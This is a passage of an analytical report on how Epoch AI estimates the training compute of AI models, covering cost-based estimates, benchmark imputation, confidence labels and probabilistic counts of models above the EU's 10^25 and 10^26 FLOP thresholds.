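Developers that keep their compute secret sometimes mention what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into compute.

Mistral Large got onto the list this way. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Mistral AI had spent less than €20 million on training the model. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, suggested on social media that Mistral had rented H100s from the cloud provider Scaleway at €1.90 an hour. At that price, €20 million would buy about 10.5 million chip-hours, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at an assumed 30% utilisation. Since the article gave €20 million as an upper limit, the true compute could easily be lower. With the other assumptions unchanged, a cost of €17 million would put the model below 10^25 FLOP.

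Anthropic was vaguer about how much compute it used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newsletter One Useful Thing described the model as one of a new generation above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then told the newsletter's author that it would not be considered a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From comments like this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a point estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, near the range's logarithmic midpoint.

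Much of the uncertainty is about what "cost" includes. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of the same training runs both at cloud rental prices and from the price of the hardware, spread over its useful life, plus electricity. Costs at rental prices were about twice as high on average. So if a company states the cost of running its own chips and an outsider converts it at rental prices, the compute estimate will be about half the true figure.

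Estimating compute from a reported cost can also give a figure that is too high. Cottier and colleagues studied four models in more detail and found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. They also assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, because of experiments and failed attempts. If "a few tens of millions" includes salaries and experiments, less of it went on the compute that the law counts. The figure also depends on how hardware is counted. For GPT-4, they estimated that the hardware and energy for the training run cost $40 million, while buying the chips and servers cost $800 million.

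### Benchmark imputation

For many closed models, trackers have no size, chip count or cost to start from, but they always have test scores. Larger training runs generally produce better scores, so a score is some evidence of how much compute was used to train the model. Epoch AI based a procedure called benchmark imputation on this relationship.

The staff first collected scores on many tests, both for models whose compute they knew and for the models they wanted to estimate. For each test they then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. The S shape makes sense because a very small model can only guess, so its score stays near the floor, while a very capable model can't do better than full marks. A curve of this type has the form

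score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where C is training compute, m is the point at which the curve is halfway up, and k sets how steeply it rises. Reading the curve backwards gives the compute that corresponds to a given score. Each test yields one estimate, and Epoch AI took the median of them. This limits the damage if a developer has trained a model especially hard for one of the tests.

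Using the curve to estimate compute from a test score works best in the middle of the curve. On a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 100%, the midpoint is 62.5%. One extra percentage point changes the compute estimate about 6.5 times as much, on a log scale, for a model that scores 97% as for one that scores 62.5%. Strong models tend to have similar scores near the top of older tests, where a difference of a point or two may be luck.

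Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, and Epoch AI expected the leading closed models of 2024 to be more efficient than Meta's Llama 3 series. It therefore fitted the curves only to models that scored at least as well as a Llama 3 model trained with the same compute would have. Including older, less efficient models would have made its compute estimates too high.

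### Testing the method

Epoch AI tested the procedure by leaving out a model whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the other models and estimating the omitted model's compute from its test scores. Because models from the same family resemble each other, it also ran a test that left out all the Llama 3 models at once. For that family it published only the compute figures, which match the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

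| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
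| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI itself calls them "fairly speculative".

Benchmark imputation wrongly places two test models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP: Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9e24 FLOP to train, and Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3e24. These were the only two test models less than a factor of two below the threshold. The test provides much less evidence about the opposite mistake, placing a large model below the threshold, because Llama 3 405B was the only test model above 10^25.

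Five of the seven estimates were too high. Overestimates would tend to put too many models on a list of those above a threshold, but seven estimates are too few to establish a bias. Every model in the test has published weights, because most models with known compute do. The closed models the method is meant for come from other companies, whose training may be more or less efficient.

Compute efficiency can differ greatly between developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. The same score could therefore imply about 26 times as much compute for a DeepSeek model as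 for a Microsoft one.

Knowing a model's developer and release date isn't enough to infer its training compute from its benchmark score. After accounting for both, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Based on their estimate of how scores rise with compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 50% and 78% with equal compute.

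For the very best models, however, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute, and they find the largest company advantages among smaller models. This supports using benchmark scores to estimate the compute of leading models, which is mostly how Epoch AI used them. But OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4.5, the top model in the study, so the compute figures behind that result are partly outside estimates too.

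### Why the method ages

Benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Mertens and colleagues found that matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. A curve fitted to models from early 2023 would therefore put a typical late-2024 model trained with 1e25 FLOP at about 7.5e25.

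For this reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025. It did impute 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released that model later that month. The GPT-4.5 figure should carry the same warning.

Reasoning models such as o1 pose a more basic problem because they score better when they spend longer on a question. Their scores depend on both the compute used in training and the compute used to answer, and the curves cannot be used to separate the two. Epoch AI excluded these models from the procedure. Most leading closed models are now reasoning models, so the method no longer covers the models that matter most for a current count.

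A newer technique avoids part of this problem by estimating a model's parameter count from how many factual questions it answers correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) introduces a test of 1,400 such questions in seven levels of obscurity. The idea is that reasoning can't produce an obscure fact the model never stored, and storing more facts takes more parameters. The researchers fitted the relationship between test score and parameter count on 93 open models of known size. For models left out of the fit, the median error in the parameter count was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

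This gives only one of the two inputs for counting operations; the amount of training data remains unknown. For mixture-of-experts models, the test also predicts the total number of parameters better than the number active for each token, which is the one the formula needs. The technique may help more with identifying duplicates. The researchers found that models with shared weights, unlike models trained separately, tend to give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts. Comparing wrong answers could therefore help show whether GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 come from the same base model.

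### Entries with no figure

Eight of the 33 models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are listed because they were presumably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed because Google probably built it on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.0 Pro because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The argument is weaker for these two Gemini models because the compute estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. A more efficient successor could match Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance with less than 10^25 FLOP.

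GPT-4.1 is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time it released GPT-4.1. Better performance doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 used more compute than GPT-4.5. But it is easier to accept that GPT-4.1 exceeded the threshold, since that would take only about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4.5.

The other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are video generators. Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and OpenAI and Google both had ample chips, so Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had probably used more compute than Meta.

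A model's quality can be weak evidence of how much compute its training used. Epoch AI found the image generator Recraft V3 near the top of the leaderboards even though its developer probably couldn't have afforded a 10^25 run. It took this as a sign that good images don't need that much compute, and put no image models on the list. It gave quality more weight for video models, but only when the company also had many chips. The video models Kling and Seedance also perform well, and Epoch AI placed them among the models it could not rule out. Seedance comes from ByteDance, one of the seven companies the search began with because they had enough hardware. Whether a video model made the list was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

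Information about companies' resources has improved since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. But large companies now have so many chips that their total capacity is no longer much help in working out which of their models are over the threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4 each month. At that rate, the whole site could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours. Capacity estimates may still rule out a small company that has too few chips.

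### What the 33 entries rest on

Epoch AI labels nine of the entries "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". The table groups them by the main evidence for each.

| Main evidence | Models | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | Inflection-2 | High-precision |
| Parameters and training tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra, Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Aramco Metabrain AI | High-precision, except Aramco (low) |
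| Hardware and training time, with company statements | Grok-2, Grok-3, GPT-4 | High-precision, except GPT-4 (low) |
| Stated cost, or a stated comparison with another model | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Inflection-2.5 | Low-precision |
| Mix of test scores and hardware or other details | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 | Low-precision |
| Mainly test scores | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Low-precision |
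| Scaling up from an earlier model | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Speculative |
| Performance and company resources, no figure | o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Speculative |

Some entries that rest mainly on test scores have a little support from other evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which is compatible with the imputed 3.6e25 FLOP. He added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, so the legal total probably doesn't include compute that a large teacher model used to generate training text.

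Epoch AI based its estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute on its own estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reasoned that the newer, larger model must have taken considerably more, and arrived at a range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. The list shows 1.5e26, one of only two figures above the 1e26 threshold, although the range extends well below that threshold.

The labels on the list don't always match those in the database behind it. Epoch AI labels database records "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". According to its *Changelog*, these terms have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024, within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 of the recorded value. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are low-precision on the list but Speculative in *Compute-intensive models*. Doubao-pro and GLM-4 are both high-precision on the list, but in the database GLM-4 is Likely and Doubao-pro, whose parameter count comes from an investors'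 forum, is Speculative. The database notes date from early 2025, so Epoch AI may have found better evidence for these two by the time it made the list, but the list cites only "parameter count and dataset size".

Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B are labelled high-precision because their developers published the inputs to the compute formula. Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Grok-2 and Grok-3 were closed when Epoch AI listed them. Two of those four estimates rest on unconfirmed model sizes, and the Grok-2 estimate depends partly on the one for GPT-4. Grok-3 has the best evidence of the four, and its estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP is so far above 10^25 that even a large error would not bring it below that threshold.

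### Other trackers

Epoch AI appears to be the only organisation that publishes a list of named models above 10^25 FLOP with its own estimates for the closed ones. Some other public sources reuse its data. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest training run to date, with monthly updates, using figures from Epoch AI's database. The cost study by Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, also takes its figures from that database.

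*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the total number of models without naming them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models keeps a table of large models and the products built on them. Rahman and colleagues used this table to find candidate models, then estimated their compute themselves.

Without a second tracker, nobody can check Epoch AI's figures for closed models against an independent set. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong, every chart and study that draws on the database repeats the error, so agreement among them doesn't confirm the estimate. The few outside checks come from developers. Anthropic, for example, wrote to a newsletter to deny that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a 10^26 FLOP model.

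## How models near a threshold are classified

Grok-3, estimated at 4.6e26 FLOP, and Mistral Large, estimated at 1.1e25, each add one to the total on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 is almost certainly above the EU threshold, but Mistral Large is about as likely to be below it as above it. To judge the total, a reader needs to know how far off each estimate could be and how many models are close enough to the threshold for the error to matter.

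### What the confidence labels mean

Each of the three confidence labels in Epoch AI's database stands for a 90% interval, the range that Epoch AI thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Label | 90% interval | Interval around an estimate of 2e25 | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 6.7e24 to 6.0e25 | Reported figures, or a calculation where only chip utilisation is unknown |
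| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 2.0e24 to 2.0e26 | A further detail is unclear, such as the number format the chips used |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 31 | 6.5e23 to 6.2e26 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Epoch AI's FAQ for the database gives almost the same factors but omits the 90% figure. If the labels are right, the true value is outside the stated range for about one record in ten.

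A model's confidence label describes the least certain of three fields (training compute, parameter count and dataset size), ignoring any that are empty. A model can therefore be labeled Speculative because of its dataset size even when its compute is better known. The label is more misleading when the compute field is empty, because it then gives no information about compute. In data that Epoch AI published in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 is labeled Confident and GPT-5.5 is labeled Likely, but neither has a compute figure.

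The labels are too coarse for some models. Meta reported the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so the uncertainty is far smaller than a factor of three. *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 as Speculative, which would allow anything from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, but the same record gives a narrower interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. DataHub's copy of the database has fields for lower and upper bounds on each model's compute. Where Epoch AI has filled these in, they are a better guide than the label.

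Epoch AI doesn't define the separate labels on its list of 33 models as intervals. Treating high-precision as Confident and low-precision as Likely is an assumption, and the database only partly supports it. Of the 14 low-precision entries, only four are Likely in *Compute-intensive models*, while seven are Speculative.

### From an interval to a probability

A 90% interval can be converted into the chance that a model exceeds a threshold, if the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. A normal distribution has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation, σ, is

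σ = log10(factor) / 1.645

This gives 0.29 for Confident, 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative. The chance that the true figure exceeds a threshold T is then

P = Φ(log10(estimate / T) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a Likely estimate of 3.8e25 and a threshold of 1e25, log10(3.8) is 0.58. Dividing by 0.61 gives 0.95, and Φ(0.95) is 0.83.

The five models below are hypothetical, and the calculation is an illustration, not a method of Epoch AI's.

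| Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Chance of exceeding 1e25 | Counted by best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8e25 | Confident | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3.8e25 | Likely | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1.1e25 | Likely | 0.53 | 1 |
| 5e25 | Speculative | 0.78 | 1 |
| 5e24 | Speculative | 0.37 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 4 |

Adding each model's probability of being above the threshold gives the expected, or average, number of models above it, which is about 3.5 here. Counting the models whose best estimates are above the threshold gives four. The fourth model has a higher estimate than the first two but is less likely than either to be above the threshold, because its estimate is much less certain.

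A model is at least 95% likely to exceed 1e25 if the bottom of its 90% interval is at or above that threshold, since only 5% of the probability lies below the interval. This requires an estimate of at least 3e25 for a Confident record, 1e26 for a Likely one and 3.1e26 for a Speculative one. For a model to be at least 95% likely to fall below the threshold, its estimate must be no higher than 3.3e24, 1e24 or 3.2e23, respectively. A model whose estimate is between these limits could reasonably be on either side.

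With the assumed mapping, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 are the only three of the 33 listed models that clearly pass the 95% test. Grok-2 is right at the limit, with 3.0e25 on the list and 2.96e25 in *Compute-intensive models*. The two Llama estimates use numbers from Meta, so Grok-3 is the only one of the three whose developer kept the inputs secret.

Failing the test is not evidence that a model is below the threshold. GPT-4 fails it, yet its probability of being above the threshold is 0.70 if "low-precision" means "Likely", and about 0.90 using GPT-4's own interval instead of the label.

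Eight of the 33 entries have no figure, so the formula can't be applied to them. For the other 25, the expected count is about 19. Treating every low-precision entry as Speculative lowers the count only to 18, so the choice of mapping affects the total less than it affects individual models.

The formula also ignores how much more common small training runs are than large ones, and treats the true figure as just as likely to be above the estimate as below it. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 1e23 in early 2024, only a few of which had reached 1e25. An uncertain estimate of 1.1e25 is therefore somewhat more likely to be too high than too low. For that reason, the probabilities here are probably a little high, especially for the Speculative entries.

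### Four entries at the edge

Inflection-2 is on the list because Inflection AI said that training took about 10^25 FLOP. The database records 1.001e25, but according to a note, the last digit comes from a software quirk and isn't real precision. A model estimated at exactly the threshold has a 50% chance of exceeding it, whatever its label. Epoch AI lists models trained with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, while the EU presumption requires more than 10^25, so a model at exactly 10^25 would be on the list without meeting the legal test.

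The entry for Inflection-2.5 is harder to justify, because Epoch AI calculated 8.4e24 FLOP and then raised the figure to 1.0e25. Inflection AI said the model took 40% of GPT-4's compute. If both the raised figure and that statement are right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25. This is possible, since GPT-4's interval extends to 4.4e25, but the interval implies only about a 30% chance that GPT-4 took 2.5e25 or more. Raising the figure for Inflection-2.5 adds a whole model to a best-guess count, but in the probability calculation, with a Likely label, it changes the model's contribution only from 0.45 to 0.50.

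Epoch AI's cost-based estimate for Mistral Large assumes about 10.5 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation. The social media post that supplied the rental price, quoted in *Compute-intensive models*, also described the training run as about three months on 4,000 H100s. Ninety days on that many chips is 8.6 million chip-hours, or 9.2e24 FLOP at the same utilisation, which is below the threshold. At 33% utilisation, the total would be above it. Large runs often exceed 30% utilisation, but the reported cost was a maximum, so the run may have used fewer chip-hours than the cost implies. A probability of about 0.53 that the model is above the threshold seems reasonable.

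Pangu Ultra, from the Chinese company Huawei, has almost the same estimate as Mistral Large but much better evidence. Huawei's paper reports 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.07e25 FLOP. If both numbers are correct, pre-training alone exceeds the 1e25 threshold, and any post-training adds to the total. Treating the model as a Confident record at 1.1e25 would give it only a 56% chance of exceeding the threshold. Pangu Ultra is much more securely above the threshold than GPT-4o, whose estimate is more than three times as high but comes from test scores.

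More recent models are also near the threshold. Epoch AI's August 2026 data lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7e24 with a Likely label, which gives it a 49% chance of exceeding the threshold. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max is listed at 1.5e25, but with a Speculative label, so its chance is only 58%.

### The 22 models that Epoch AI can't rule out

These 22 models are not on the list of 33. Some have an estimate whose interval overlaps 1e25. For the rest, there was too little information for an estimate, but the model's leaderboard position and its developer's resources made a large training run plausible. Epoch AI names two of the 22 in its account of the list, the video generators Kling and Seedance.

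The estimates in *Compute-intensive models* suggest other possible members of the group of 22. The table lists six unconfirmed candidates, all recorded just below the threshold.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Chance of exceeding 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1.5 | 9.3e24 | Speculative | 0.49 |
| Reka Core | 8.4e24 | Speculative | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9e24 | Confident | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8e24 | Confident | 0.35 |
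| GPT-4o mini | 7.4e24 | Speculative | 0.44 |
| PaLM 2 | 7.3e24 | Likely | 0.41 |

A best-guess count includes none of these six models, but their probabilities of exceeding 1e25 add up to 2.5. That sum is too high, because Meta and Alibaba published the size and approximate training data of their two models, and counting the training operations from those figures puts both well below 1e25. GPT-4o mini also has its own interval, 3.2e24 to 2.1e25, which gives it a probability of about 0.36 instead of 0.44.

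The case for placing Reka Core below the threshold is weaker. Reka AI, a start-up, had not finished training the model when it published its technical report. Epoch AI assumed two months of training on 2,500 H100 chips and 2,500 older A100s, running at 50% utilisation. A third month at the same rate would have taken the total to 1.3e25 FLOP. The PaLM 2 estimate uses parameter and token counts from documents leaked to CNBC. If the documents were accurate, the model is below the threshold.

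Epoch AI probably didn't choose the 22 models by applying the labels mechanically. In the August 2026 data, Llama 3.1 8B has an estimate of 1.2e24 FLOP and a Likely label, so its nominal interval reaches 1.2e25. That much compute is implausible for a model with eight billion parameters trained on a known amount of data.

Candidates of the second kind are harder to identify. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and Mistral Medium 3 qualify because they are closed models from well-funded companies and have no compute figure. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks are probably below the threshold because they are small, might also qualify.

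Epoch AI has kept models with uncertain compute separate since it began tracking large models. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues published two tables for the 10^23 threshold, one of 81 models with known compute and one of 86 models that might exceed it. To build the second table, they took models from 2022 onwards with unknown compute, removed fine-tuned versions and any with fewer than three billion parameters or ten billion training data points, then checked the rest by hand.

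Leaving out the 22 makes the total too low on average, while counting every listed model in full makes it too high. If the 22 had an average chance of 30% each, the expected number above the threshold would be between six and seven. That would roughly cancel the drop of six that comes from counting the 25 estimated entries by their probabilities instead of by best guesses. A total of 33 could therefore be nearly right even if several listed models are actually below the threshold.

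### Why the errors don't cancel out

The expected count for the 25 entries is 19. Many of the estimates share inputs, so a mistake in one input can shift several of them in the same direction. The count is therefore less certain than it would be with independent errors, which would largely cancel and give a 90% range of about 16 to 22.

Epoch AI estimated seven of the entries mainly from test scores, using curves fitted to the same few models. If leading closed developers trained their models more efficiently than those few were trained, all seven estimates are too high. If the estimates are too high by a factor of two, the true figures for two of the seven would be below 1e25. At a factor of four, which is within the range of errors Epoch AI found when it tested the method, all but GPT-4.5 would be below it.

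If all seven models are treated as Likely, the expected number above the threshold is 5.4 whether or not their compute estimates share errors, but the spread around that number depends heavily on whether they do.

| Outcome for the seven models | Independent errors | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| All seven exceed 1e25 | 14% | 63% |
| None exceeds 1e25 | About 1 in 50,000 | 9% |

The true values lie somewhere between those in the two columns, because the estimates share a method but each model has its own test results and developer.

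Errors also spread where Epoch AI based one estimate on another. A mistake in the GPT-4 estimate affects the estimates for Inflection-2.5 and Grok-2, a mistake in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate affects those for both Claude 4 models, and a mistake in the Mistral Large estimate affects the one for Mistral Large 2. If good video generation takes less compute than the comparison with Movie Gen suggests, all three video models on the list could be below the threshold.

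The difference between the EU's and Epoch AI's accounting rules affects even more models at once. Epoch AI's figure is likely to be lower than the legal total for any model trained on a lot of private synthetic data, and better information about chips or parameter counts wouldn't correct this.

If a single error shifted all 25 entries, each in proportion to the width of its interval, the 90% range for the count would run from three or four to 25. This is an extreme case, since a mistake about GPT-4o doesn't affect the published figures for Llama 3.1. But the range of 16 to 22 is certainly too narrow.

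### The same calculation at 10^26

Only two models on the 2025 list, Grok-3 (4.6e26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5e26), have estimates above 1e26. Grok-3's probability of exceeding that threshold is 0.99 if "high-precision" means Confident. Claude Opus 4's is 0.58, but it could just as well have been 0.5, because the logarithmic midpoint of Epoch AI's range for the model is exactly 1e26.

GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4e25 FLOP, had a 37% chance of exceeding 1e26, and a best-guess count would have left it out. In its August 2026 data, Epoch AI raised the estimate to 3.8e26 and labeled it Likely, which raises the probability to 83%. The new estimate is 5.9 times the old one, which is within the interval for a Likely record but larger than the errors of up to a factor of five that Epoch AI found when it tested benchmark imputation.

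The upward revision for GPT-4.5 is surprising, since imputation should tend to overestimate newer models. If the new figure is right, the imputed one was far too low. The revision also removes the apparent conflict between the old GPT-4.5 figure and the higher estimates of how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 used. GPT-5 is at 6.6e25 in the August data, with a Speculative label and a 42% chance of exceeding 1e26.

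The estimate for Grok-3 has dropped to 3.5e26 and is now rated only Likely, so the model's probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.81. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have no compute figure in the August data. Epoch AI hasn't necessarily withdrawn its estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because the data comes from a comparison of test scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving imputed compute out of any analysis of how scores relate to compute. That wouldn't explain the missing figure for Claude Opus 4, which was scaled up from an earlier model.

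A model is at least 95% likely to exceed 1e26 only if its compute estimate is at least 3e26 for a Confident record, 1e27 for a Likely one or 3.1e27 for a Speculative one. Grok-3 met this standard on the 2025 list but does not meet it with its 2026 estimate and label. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 also fall short. Grok 4 has the largest estimate of the three, 5.0e26, but its label is Speculative. Each of the three is probably above the threshold, and the expected number above it is 2.4.

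The formula gives an expected count of 4.6 models above 1e26 for the 25 figures on the 2025 list, compared with two by best guess. The expected count is higher than the best-guess count here, though it was lower at 1e25, because many more of the listed models are just below 1e26 than above it. Part of the excess comes from models that other evidence puts below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds 0.22 to the count, although Anthropic said that it was not a 10^26 model, and Llama 3.1 405B adds 0.07 despite a reported total of 3.8e25. When many entries are below a threshold, wide intervals inflate the expected count by several models, so the sum is useful only after someone has checked for evidence that rules particular models out.

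### Do developers aim to stay just below?

Developers have a reason to stop just short of a threshold, since that avoids the duties attached to it. Such an incentive can produce what economists call bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a legal limit. There is no good public evidence of bunching in training compute.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to show whether models cluster just below a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate is only 3% below the EU threshold, but its interval runs from 9.7e23 to 9.7e25, so the small gap gives little reason to suspect that the developer aimed to stay under the threshold. Even a Confident estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of two, so a cluster of models at 9e24 would appear scattered on both sides of the threshold.

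Models with published inputs are more informative, and several, including Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-72B, have totals between 6e24 and 8e24 FLOP. Their shared size of about 70 billion parameters is a simpler explanation for this than an effort to stay under the EU threshold. Meta had already used that size for Llama 2 in July 2023, five months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* suggest a practical advantage, since a model of this size should fit on a single server node, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama has to be split across two. Meta also published the figures for that larger model, whose total is nearly four times the EU threshold.

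Training runs have also stayed smaller than some people expected, possibly for reasons other than avoiding the higher threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to companies putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before paying for a long pre-training run. Grok 4 is an example of the risk. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

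The closest thing to direct evidence is Anthropic's message to a newsletter that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model. The company evidently knew its model was below that threshold and cared enough to correct the record. It didn't say it had limited the training run to stay below the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is too far below 10^26 to suggest that it had.

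## How many models are above the lines and how fast the number grows

The most recent public count of AI models above 10^25 FLOP is about eighteen months old. Three counts came out between April and the middle of 2025: one in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, one in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and a list of 33 models that Epoch AI compiled from its own searches.

| Date of count | Source | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Unit |
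|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 | Foundation models |
| June 2025 | Epoch AI | Over 30 | No figure | Publicly announced models |
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI | 33, plus 22 not ruled out | 2 | Publicly disclosed models, without separate entries for variants |

The figure of "over 30 models" therefore dates from June 2025, even when it is quoted in 2026. The two counts of models above 10^26 must also refer to different pairs. The list contains Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month after the first count.

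Developers released or announced four of the 33 models in 2023, about 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first five months of 2025. That is roughly one and a half a month in 2024 and more than two a month in early 2025. Epoch AI put the 2024 average higher, at roughly two a month. The 33 models come from 12 developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them.

### The public record since mid-2025

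In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list still had 33 models. The latest were the Claude 4 models and Google's Veo 3, all from May 2025, and Llama 4 Behemoth was still listed as in training.

Epoch AI is still collecting data, and its database grew from 3,545 models in mid-June 2026 to 3,731 by late November. But it seems to have shifted its attention to chips, data centres and capabilities. Between mid-September and mid-November 2026, it added at least ten items to its *Data Insights* series, on subjects from chip shipments to the use of AI in mathematics papers, and none was a new count of models above a threshold.

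Some later models do have a compute estimate in the data that Epoch AI published in 2026. Many of the most capable ones don't.

| Model | Compute estimate (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | 6.6e25 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5e25 | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7e24 | Likely |
| GPT-5.5 | None | Likely |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Confident |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Likely |
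| Gemini 3 Flash | None | Unknown |

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. So either GPT-6 Astra took less compute than that or Epoch AI had no usable estimate for it.

Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 models, or 38% of its database. This share is a poor guide to coverage of the leading models, because the database goes back to 1950 and includes many small academic systems. But the missing figures affect anyone who updates the count by filtering the data. Epoch AI's interactive charts show only models with an estimate to plot, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives no value for a model without a compute figure. Even in 2025, a filter for 10^25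 FLOP would have missed eight of the 33 models, because Epoch AI had listed those eight without an estimate.

### How Epoch AI forecasts the count

There is no current count, so the best available guide is a pair of forecasts from spring 2025. Epoch AI published one in May, covering models above 10^26 FLOP and several other thresholds. It counts only "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

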